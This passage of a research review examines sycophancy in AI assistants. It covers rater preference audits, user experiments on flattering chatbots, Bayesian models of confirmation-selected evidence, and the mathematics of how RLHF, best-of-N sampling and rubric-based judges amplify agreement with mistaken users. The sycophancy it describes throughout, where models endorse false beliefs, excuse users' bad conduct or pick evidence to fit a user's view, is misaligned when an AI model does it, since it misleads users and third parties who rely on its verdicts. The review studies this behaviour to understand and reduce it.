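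These studies changed assistants through fine-tuning, prompting or edits to a model's internals, and none trained a policy against an evaluator that penalises agreement. The closest evidence on evaluators comes from Fein and colleagues, who tried to remove the agreement bonus from five reward models. In each model's internal representation, they found and deleted a direction that separates agreeing with a user's suggested answer from disagreeing with it. They tested the models on four sets of questions, and the rate at which a model moved from a correct answer to the user's wrong one fell in 17 of 20 model and question-set combinations, with 12 of the reductions statistically significant. One model got clearly worse on mathematics questions, where its rate rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. Deleting the direction is an imprecise way to correct a reward model, and a developer who tries it would need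 to retest the model on each kind of question, including questions on which the user is right.

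## Whether people want agreement and whether it serves them

Most of the case for an agreeable evaluator assumes that people prefer responses that agree with them and that these responses are good for them. Either assumption could be true without the other. The evidence on preference comes mainly from records of which responses people chose, and the evidence on benefit comes from experiments that measured what people believed and intended after an assistant agreed with them.

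### What raters choose

The idea that raters reward agreement owes much to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature raised a response's chance of being picked, with the others held fixed.

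No single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped a response win, so these results don't show which people choose when a response can't both be truthful and match their beliefs.

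Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. Crowdworkers chose between a response that agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. The agreeing responses were unusually persuasive, because the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

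The reward model used to train Claude 2 made similar choices. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the agreeing response to an explained correction 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, as in "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", it preferred the agreeing response 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. The 95% figure probably overstates its preference for agreement, since a one-line reply would lose to a detailed one for other reasons too.

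The crowdworkers in this test didn't hold the misconceptions themselves. They were judging someone else's conversation and had no internet access, so the test measured whether they could spot a persuasive falsehood. It didn't measure how people react when a response contradicts their own beliefs.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' audit of preference data came closer to it. The audit covered 41,783 interactions from three datasets: 18,060 from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between responses, and 10,964 from Community Alignment, where people from five countries chose among four responses. Splitting each four-way choice into pairs gave 32,891 comparisons for Community Alignment. An automated grader scored every response from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (explicit validation).

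| Dataset | Preferred response was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often tied on agreeableness. When they differed, people picked the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. In the Bradley-Terry model, those rates correspond to score differences of roughly 0.36 and 0.10. Even if agreement fully explained these preferences, a reward model that learned an average bonus of this size would still rank the cautious sales report from the earlier example, which led by 1.0, above the confirming one.

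These averages are rough. Two other graders found gaps in the same direction in every dataset. But when any two graders compared the same pair of responses, they agreed on which was more agreeable, or that the pair was tied, only 54% to 61% of the time. Random grading errors shrink a gap, so people's preference for agreement may be somewhat stronger than the table suggests.

The averages also combine cases where agreement was right with cases where it was wrong. The next table gives the gap for four kinds of claim. The "moral" kind includes claims about how people should treat each other.

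| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | -2.3 |

People preferred agreement with valid claims in all three datasets. On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable response, by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A reward model trained on the Chatbot Arena votes would therefore learn to side with people who are behaving badly, unlike one trained on the Community Alignment choices.

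Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted responses that agreed or pushed back inappropriately. The preferred response was more likely than the rejected one to agree inappropriately, but only by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. It was less likely to push back inappropriately, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. So in each dataset people avoided inappropriate pushback slightly more than they favoured inappropriate agreement.

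*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points to a similarly small effect. It compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets. The preferred responses more often validated the user's feelings or perspective (38% against 33%) and more often avoided clear guidance (58% against 54%). The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing of the problem.

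### Who is asked, and in what role

The disagreement over invalid moral claims may come from what people were asked to do for each dataset. A Chatbot Arena voter may pick the response they like, and someone who has just defended their own conduct may not like one that criticises it. HH-RLHF crowdworkers were pretending to have written the requests. Community Alignment annotators were contributing to a dataset about diverse values, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest this may have led them to judge responses with those values in mind.

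The datasets differ in more than the role, though. Chatbot Arena usually pairs responses from different models, which can differ in many ways besides agreement. It also has a larger share of users who signal that they don't want to be contradicted. When these users made valid claims, the agreeable response led by 21.8 points, compared with 13.4 points for users who seemed open to disagreement. When users in the second group made invalid claims, the less agreeable response led by 3.5 points.

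The gap also varied by subject. Among Community Alignment's American annotators, it was +10.1 points for invalid factual claims and -14.2 points for contested claims about the user's own character or abilities. Both figures rest on only a few hundred comparisons, but they suggest that no single number can describe how much people like agreement. None of these datasets varied only the rater's role, so they can't be used to isolate its effect.

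In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had people talk to a chatbot about things in which they had a stake. In one experiment, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week. In another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Each person talked to one of four versions of the same model: an objective one told to put accuracy before agreement, a default one with no special instructions, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one.

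On a test of truthfulness in which a simulated user kept disputing the answers, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Yet people rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the default. Naveed and Fain contrast this with an international survey in which people who were asked what they expect from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value.

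However, neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the default. With only about 50 people per version in each experiment, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. The default, which agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, may also have been agreeable enough already to satisfy most people. Still, the result fits the audit's finding about unwarranted criticism. People seem to dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy additional praise, so a developer who raises an agreement bonus beyond a certain point may lose accuracy without gaining approval.

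### What agreement does to people's judgement

The best-known evidence on whether agreement serves people is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One dataset was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. Forum users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

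They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the author of one of four such posts and read a response that either excused or criticised the author's behaviour. In the third, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives to a chatbot, which either took their side or opposed them over eight rounds of conversation.

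People who were flattered felt more justified and less inclined to make amends. In the live conversations, they rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, an increase of about 25%. Their willingness to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour was about 10% lower. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where the sense of being right rose by 43% to 62% and willingness to make amends fell by 21% to 28%. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

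The same participants rated the flattering system's responses as 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. They often described it as "objective" or "fair". Cheng and colleagues also told some people that a response came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but the flattery swayed their judgement just as much. A friendlier tone didn't change the effect on judgement either, which suggests that the content of the response caused the harm.

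It is less clear how much of the harm came from flattery. The comparison chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). The experiment therefore compared a chatbot that always excused people with one that always blamed them. Without a neutral version, it can't show how much each one affected people. Nobody had established who was at fault in these real conflicts either, so some participants may have been right to feel justified.

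The imagined quarrels avoid the second problem, because forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They are fairly convincing evidence that an agreeable response can dissuade people from making an apology they owe. But the researchers measured intentions after a single exchange, so it is unknown whether people repaired fewer relationships as a result.

Agreement doesn't always do measurable harm. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between their four versions in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their finished emails, which were complaints about the wrong headphones and a noisy neighbour. People who discussed policy with the objective version were more likely to become less confident than those who used the default version. Whether that served them depends on how confident they should have been, which the experiment couldn't determine.

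### How a rational user becomes certain without learning anything

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that these effects can occur without vanity or wishful thinking. Its argument concerns a user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule but wrongly assumes that the chatbot supplies a fair sample of the evidence.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that a sales campaign worked and a 40% chance that it did nothing. The analyst asks a chatbot how individual shops did. If the campaign worked, 80% of shops would show a rise in sales, and if it did nothing, 50% would. Each rise multiplies the odds that the campaign worked by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each fall multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

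A fair chatbot picks shops at random. If the campaign did nothing, ten shops will typically include five rises and five falls. The odds go from 1.5 to 1.5 × 1.6^5 × 0.4^5, or about 0.16, so the analyst's belief drops from 60% to 14%. In general, after the initial data d0 and n further examples, the log of the belief in a hypothesis h is, up to a constant,

log p(h | d0) + log p(d1 | h) + ... + log p(dn | h)

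When the examples come from the real world, this sum increasingly favours whichever hypothesis fits the real world best.

A sycophantic chatbot identifies the hypothesis the user believes, h*, and then draws examples from p(d | h*), as if that hypothesis were true. If the analyst says the campaign worked, the chatbot typically shows eight rises and two falls. The odds that it worked become 1.5 × 1.6^8 × 0.4^2, or about 10.3, so the analyst is 91% sure of something false. Every shop could be real and every figure accurate, and the analyst's arithmetic is correct. The analyst's mistake is to treat examples chosen to fit a belief as independent evidence for it.

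The effect on a group is stranger. Imagine 100 analysts who all start at 60%, and suppose that each states a hypothesis with the probability they give it, so 60 say that the campaign worked and 40 say that it did nothing. After one example each, about 68 of them have seen a rise, which takes their belief to 71%, and 32 have seen a fall, which takes theirs to 37.5%. The average is still 60%, and it would be the same whether or not the campaign had worked. Batista and Griffiths prove this for any set of hypotheses:

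average of p(h | d0, d1) = p(h | d0)

As the conversations continue, each analyst becomes more confident in the hypothesis they first stated, but the group learns nothing because its average belief stays the same. The average stays exactly the same only if people state hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If all 100 analysts said that the campaign had worked, the average belief that it had worked would rise, whether or not it had.

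To see whether real people behave this way, the researchers gave 557 participants a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they stated a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence that satisfied the rule. The chatbot chose its sequences differently for each group of participants.

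| Sequences the chatbot gave | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0-100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | -56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | -20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by the chatbot without instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A typical participant guessed that the numbers go up by two. A sequence such as 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the true rule, so it raises confidence without helping the participant find the rule. Random even numbers soon disprove the guess, which is unpleasant but useful. The ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions to flatter, did about as badly as the one built to confirm guesses.

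The difference in discovery between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot is large and clear, but the gap between contradicting and confirming sequences could be due to chance, and the gap between contradicting sequences and the ordinary chatbot was only just significant. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. But counting them all as failing to find the rule would lower the random group's discovery rate only to about 25%.

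A fifth group talked to a chatbot that was instructed to praise their thinking enthusiastically but not told which sequences to choose, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Praise may do less harm than the choice of evidence, though the researchers didn't report a test of this difference. If so, removing compliments from the responses an evaluator scores highest would leave most of the problem in place. An evaluator that gives a bonus for agreement can select evidence in much the same way when it picks one of sixteen draft reports, since it will score the draft whose facts suit the analyst highest.

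### From approval to interest

The argument that people's approval justifies an agreeable evaluator can be set out in four steps:

1. People approve of responses that agree with them.
2. What people approve of is what they want.
3. Adults are the best judges of their own interests, so getting what they want is good for them.
4. An evaluator that rewards agreement is therefore good for the people who use it.

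The preference data give the opening claim limited support, since the effect is small on average and reverses in some groups. The inference that people want what they approve of is shakier. The participants who called a flattering chatbot "objective" were approving of objectivity they hadn't received. Someone who praises an adviser for objectivity presumably wants an objective adviser, and would be annoyed to learn that theirs agrees with everyone. The users who initially seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o update may have been in the same position.

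A defender can reply that an informed adult may choose flattery anyway. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant and picked the one they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, well above the third expected by chance. Those who picked it seem to have known roughly what they were choosing, since they tended to say it understood them best but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

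Users' opinions are also divided. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that about 10% of the user discussions it examined were positive about ChatGPT's sycophancy or related behaviour, while about 9.5% expressed serious concern. Some of the satisfied users may have good reasons. For example, someone who has just lost a parent may want to hear that they did everything they could, rather than have the medical decisions reviewed.

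The reply is persuasive when people want company or comfort, but much less so when they want a verdict, because they usually ask for one to find something out. A person may knowingly choose a friend who never criticises them, but they would gain little from a bathroom scale that subtracts five kilos. They could correct for the scale's error if they knew its size. They usually can't do this with an evaluator, because they see only a single score or the winning response, not how much the evaluator added for telling them what they wanted to hear.

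Telling people that a system may flatter them helps only partly. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a perfectly rational user who starts undecided on a yes-or-no question and discusses it with a chatbot for 100 rounds. In some rounds the chatbot presents whatever evidence best supports the user's latest opinion, and in the rest it picks a true fact at random. They ran 10,000 conversations for each rate of flattery and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the wrong answer.

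Users who knew the chatbot might flatter them, and who worked out how often it did, ended up wrong much less often than those who trusted it. But when it flattered them in 10% to 50% of rounds, they still ended up wrong more often than with a fair chatbot. At higher rates, the flattery was so obvious that they stopped listening. Limiting the chatbot to true facts helped users who didn't suspect it, but informed users did worse with a truthful flatterer than with one that made things up, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect than invention. Bias may be similarly hard to detect in an evaluator whose bonus changes only some of its verdicts.

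These are simulations of ideal reasoners, and real people may not even try to correct for flattery. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier research in which some users noticed the flattery and didn't mind, including one who described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

Even a user who knew the exact size of the bias would lose information. Suppose a fair evaluator picks the sales report that confirms a campaign worked 80% of the time when it did work and 20% of the time when it didn't. An analyst who was undecided before seeing that report can then be 80% sure that the campaign worked. Now suppose a bonus raises those rates to 95% and 70%. An analyst who doesn't know about the bonus will still be 80% sure, while one who knows its exact effect will correctly be only about 58% sure. Informed consent protects the second analyst from overconfidence, but even with full disclosure,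 the evaluator's choice is much less informative than it was without the bonus.

Telling people what they want to hear also affects others who never agreed to it. In the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, the person waiting for an apology had no say in whether the other one consulted a flattering chatbot. The same is true of a manager who sets next year's advertising budget using the analyst's report and its high score. The analyst can't accept the risk of being misled on the manager's behalf. The manager would have to agree too, and it is hard to see why they would want a score that goes up whenever the analyst was hoping for good news.

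## How training responds to an evaluator that rewards agreement

When a developer trains a policy on an evaluator's scores, a bonus for agreement can affect every conversation the policy later has. How much the policy changes depends on the size of the bonus, how hard the developer optimises, and how often the policy agreed with mistaken users before training.

### How agreeable reward models already are

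Fein and colleagues measured how often five reward models favor the answer a user suggested on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Each model had ranked the right answer first when the user suggested nothing, so an ideal model would favor a wrong suggestion 0% of the time and a right one 100%.

| Reward model | Followed a wrong suggestion | Followed a right suggestion | Difference (points) |
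|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | -3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 41.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 40.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 58.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 72.2 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, switched from the right answer to a wrong one about 40% of the time even when the user suggested the right one, so any suggestion seems to make its answers less stable. If a wrong suggestion had only this effect, those switches would be spread evenly over the three wrong options, and DeBERTa would choose the user's option about 13% of the time. It actually did so 63% of the time, so most of the effect is probably agreement.

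The AllenAI model and the larger Skywork-Qwen model both follow correct users almost always, but one follows mistaken users 58% of the time and the other 24%. A reward model can evidently use good information from users without following bad information nearly as often. High general quality offers little protection against following mistaken users, though. Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues wrote, yet it dropped nearly a third of its right answers to agree with the user.

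*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* reports a similar test on free-form responses. In a typical prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think the answer is yes. For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer with "Are you sure?" It was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

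These figures are less precise than they look. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, so they may differ in confidence or warmth as well as in agreement, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. A few prompts also contain no real error, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. Still, the test suggests that the evaluator rewards agreement on a sizeable minority of questions and correction on the rest.

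Neither test involved training a policy, so neither shows how much a given bonus would change a policy's behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* addresses that question with a mathematical argument.

### From a gap in scores to a change in behaviour

RLHF raises the policy's scores while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point, the base policy. For each prompt, the training looks for the policy that maximises

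average score - (1/β) × KL(new policy, base policy)

KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β is the optimisation strength, and a larger β makes the penalty count for less. The best policy has a simple form. If r(y) is the score of response y, then

new(y) = base(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the base policy by a weight that grows exponentially with the response's score. It then divides by Z, the average weight under the base policy, so that the probabilities add up to one. Real training only approximates this "tilted" version of the base policy, because developers have limited computing power and the policy is a neural network that can't adjust each probability separately.

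Now let g(y) be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of g is the rate of agreement. Under the tilted policy, this average is the base policy's average of g × e^(βr) divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate gives

change in agreement = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is positive when, among the responses the base policy already writes, agreeing ones tend to carry larger weights than correcting ones. The ideal training makes the policy more sycophantic only in that case.

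Because g is always 0 or 1, the formula simplifies. Suppose the base policy agrees with probability p, and that agreeing responses have an average weight of m1 and correcting ones an average weight of m0. Then

change in agreement = p(1 - p)(m1 - m0) / Z

or, equivalently, the new odds of agreement are the old odds times m1/m0.

Suppose the sales campaign did nothing, the analyst believes it worked, and the base policy confirms this belief in 40% of its drafts. If every confirming draft scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one and β is 2, m1/m0 is e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72. The odds of agreement rise from 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, to 1.81, so the trained policy confirms the false belief 64% of the time. If the correcting drafts score 0.5 higher instead, the odds fall to 0.25, and the policy confirms the belief about 20% of the time.

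The same gap has very different effects on policies that start elsewhere:

| Agreement before training | After, if agreement scores 0.5 higher | After, if correction scores 0.5 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 23% | 4% |
| 40% | 64% | 20% |
| 90% | 96% | 77% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 97% |

Training barely changes a policy that almost always gives the same answer, because p(1 - p), where p is the probability that it confirms the false belief, is close to zero. This training only shifts probability between responses that the policy already produces. If the policy almost never confirms the belief, the evaluator has few confirming drafts to reward. Likewise, a policy that almost always agrees produces few corrections for training to reinforce.

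A policy that usually gives the right answer before training is protected only from a modest amount of optimisation against a biased evaluator. Even the small rise from 1% to 2.7% nearly triples the number of people who get the wrong answer. With β at 10 instead of 2, the same policy would end up agreeing about 60% of the time.

### Why the average gap can mislead

With weak optimisation, the weight e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in agreement comes to roughly

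β × p(1 - p) × (average score of agreeing responses - average score of correcting ones)

The difference in brackets is the mean reward gap. For the analyst's case with β at 0.1, the formula predicts a rise of 0.1 × 0.24 × 0.5, or 1.2 percentage points. A developer who trains only lightly can therefore predict the direction of the change by averaging some scores, which is how the researchers got their 30% to 40%.

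Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of confirming drafts score 0 and the other 5%, which are exceptionally persuasive, score 4. Confirming drafts average only 0.2, so the evaluator looks safe. With β at 0.5, training reduces agreement from 40% to about 35%. With β at 2, agreement rises to 93%, because a draft that scores 4 has a weight of e^8, or nearly 3,000.

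An evaluator that favours agreement on average can also train a policy to correct people, if a few outstanding corrections get the highest scores. Testing average scores is therefore not enough to show that an evaluator is suitable for heavy use. The developer also needs to know which responses score highest, and these may be too rare to appear in a small sample.

### How raters' choices create the gap

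A reward model learns its scores from comparisons, and only some comparisons affect the gap. If both responses agree with the user, or both correct them, the rater's choice says nothing about agreement against correction. The informative comparisons are mixed pairs, with one response of each kind. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* summarises them in one number for each prompt, the mixed-pair bias:

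B = average over mixed pairs of ln(P(agreeing response wins) / P(correcting response wins))

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices correctly and the data are unlimited, the mean reward gap equals B. A reward model would learn the gap of 0.5 in the analyst's case from raters who pick the confirming draft in 62% of mixed pairs. The audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar rate, 59%, in two datasets, though those comparisons include many true claims.

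B averages log-odds rather than win rates, so the reward model can learn to penalise agreement even when raters favour it in most comparisons. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of mixed pair. Agreement wins 60% of the time in nine of them and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing response is absurd. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the first nine kinds add 0.36 to B and the tenth subtracts 0.46, so the learned gap is slightly negative.

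Real choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and a large enough misfit can break the link between B and the gap. The researchers show that if every win probability for a mixed pair lies between 10% and 90%, each percentage point of average error in the model's predictions can lower the gap by at most 0.11. A bias of 0.5 is therefore guaranteed to survive an average error of 2 points, but not an error of 5.

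Balancing the data by topic doesn't remove this bias. If half the analysts hoped a campaign had worked, half hoped it had failed, and raters favoured whichever draft confirmed the analyst's hope, the dataset would show no preference for good news over bad. It would also pass a check for political or commercial slant, but the reward model would still learn to score agreement highly.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. The researchers conjecture that shared false beliefs have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, so they expect data collected that way to produce more sycophantic policies. They haven't tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings such as those OpenAI added in its April 2025 update are an especially risky source of training data, because the user who holds the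 belief also gives the rating.

### Choosing the best of several responses

Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy alone, but it responds to a bonus in much the same way as training does. Let U(y) be the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than y. Then

change in agreement = N × Cov(g, U^(N-1))

Raising U to the power N - 1 makes all but the best responses negligible when N is large. Unlike the result for training, this result describes exactly what happens in practice, as long as no two drafts tie for the top score.

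Suppose that 40% of the policy's drafts confirm the analyst's belief, that 70% of the drafts in the top tenth by score do, and that agreement is otherwise unrelated to score. With 4 drafts, the highest-scoring one is in the top tenth 34% of the time, and the analyst sees a confirming report 48% of the time. With 16 drafts, those figures rise to 81% and 64%. Generating more drafts to improve the report makes the chosen one more likely to be wrong.

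The researchers tested the prediction by sorting prompts according to whether a reward model scored agreeing or corrective responses higher on average. They then used best-of-N sampling, in which the same reward model picked the highest-scoring of N responses from an instruction-tuned Llama 3. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. This is unsurprising, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the responses. But the responses used for sorting came from a different model that was explicitly told to agree or correct, so the test shows that a scoring gap measured on artificial responses carries over to ordinary ones.

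They also compared the same Llama with a version trained with reinforcement learning, which was more sycophantic. This fits the theory, but a single pair of models isn't enough to show that a bonus for agreement caused the difference.

### Rubrics that reward agreement without mentioning it

If sycophancy enters through raters' preferences, one remedy is to rely less on raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* presents its results as some support for using feedback from explicit rules or other models. An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests that this change alone may not be enough, because written rules can contain the same bias.

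The researchers began with 3,602 value labels from a catalogue of values that an AI had expressed in real conversations. A language model picked out those that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses, and the researchers kept 20, including empathy, mentorship and social harmony. Another model then wrote two rubrics for each value, an "emphasised" one that rewarded the value and a "suppressed" one that rewarded its opposite. As the earlier quotations show, the emphasised rubrics often come close to requiring sycophancy. The one for user compliance rewards responses that "never push back or express disagreement".

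The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, with each of the 40 rubrics, and one more with a neutral judge. In each of 1,000 steps, the policy wrote groups of eight responses to ordinary chat prompts and an LLM judge marked them from 1 to 5. The training method, called GRPO, then compares each response with its own group:

advantage = (score - group average) / group standard deviation

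A response with a positive advantage becomes more likely. Because the advantage is divided by the standard deviation, small differences in score can have large effects. Suppose one response in eight flatters the user and gets a 5, while the other seven get a 4. The flattering response has an advantage of about 2.6, and the others have about -0.4. These advantages would be the same if the other seven had scored 1. A judge with a slight preference for agreement can therefore affect training as much as one with a strong preference, as long as nothing else separates the scores. If all eight responses agree with the user, or all correct them, a preference for agreement doesn't separate the scores, as with the policy that already gives nearly the same answer every time.

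Every policy trained on an emphasised rubric ended up more sycophantic than its suppressed counterpart. On 3,328 test messages, the emphasised group agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, the suppressed group 36.93% and the neutral policy 37.89%. The difference between the two groups is 2.95 percentage points, and about two thirds of it comes from the emphasised policies scoring above the neutral one. It grew steadily during training:

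| Training step | Difference in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

The difference was still growing when training stopped, so longer training could have pushed it above 2.95. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 5.98 points, followed by narrative integrity at 4.66. The explicit demand for user compliance had an effect of only 3.73 points.

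These effects are small for rubrics that penalise disagreement so openly, and much smaller than the 24 points in the analyst's case. Part of the reason may be that the training prompts came from everyday conversations, many of which probably contain no false claim to agree with, whereas the test messages were designed to invite agreement. The fairly short training may also have limited the effects.

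Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, so the experiment can't show how often rubrics in real use have this problem. It covers one small model and one training method, and they note that larger models, or a stronger penalty on drifting from the starting policy, might reduce the effect.

A second set of runs with 20 randomly chosen values makes the finding more credible. Emphasising self-expression led to more inappropriate agreement than suppressing self-expression did, while emphasising clinical precision or realistic expectations reduced inappropriate agreement. Whether such agreement rises or falls seems to depend on what the rubric says about agreement, not on whether it promotes a value at all. A developer can therefore check the rubric for an unintended reward for agreement.

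### Sycophancy that precedes preference training

All of this concerns what an evaluator adds to a policy and doesn't explain the base policy's 40%. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most sycophancy is present before preference training begins.

They studied three families of small open models whose developers publish the model after each stage of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. Instruction tuning then trains it to imitate example answers to prompts. Preference training comes next, and in these families it adjusts the policy from preference data without a separate reward model. In theory, its optimum is the same tilted policy as RLHF's. Two of the families then go through a final round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally come from checking whether an answer is correct.

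Yang and colleagues ran three tests on every copy. The first measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user disputes it. In the second, a user describes their background and beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports, so a neutral score is 50%. The third is ELEPHANT, the test of social validation. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
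|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Validates socially | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
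| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one. The average change across all nine was close to zero. Instruction tuning had much larger effects, especially on social validation, which rose by 27 to 35 points.

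Yang and colleagues also report that the models had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score by the end of instruction tuning. That percentage somewhat understates the contribution of preference training, because even a model that ignored the user's opinion would score 50 on the opinion test. Tülu 3's score on that test rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference training, and 7.2 of those points, more than a third, came from preference training.

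To find out which data might be responsible, they located a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguishes sycophantic answers from others, and measured how strongly different training examples activate it. Instruction and preference data activated it about equally on average. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples as preference examples, and in every model family the four datasets that activated it most strongly were instruction datasets.

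Yang and colleagues describe this as suggestive, not as proof of cause. Counting examples is also an imperfect way to compare the two stages, because instruction tuning teaches a model to imitate whole examples, whereas preference training pushes it towards whatever distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. In all three families, the preferred responses activated the sycophantic direction more strongly than the rejected ones, so the preference data did contain some pressure towards sycophancy, even where the measured behaviour didn't get worse.

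### How far the findings can be reconciled

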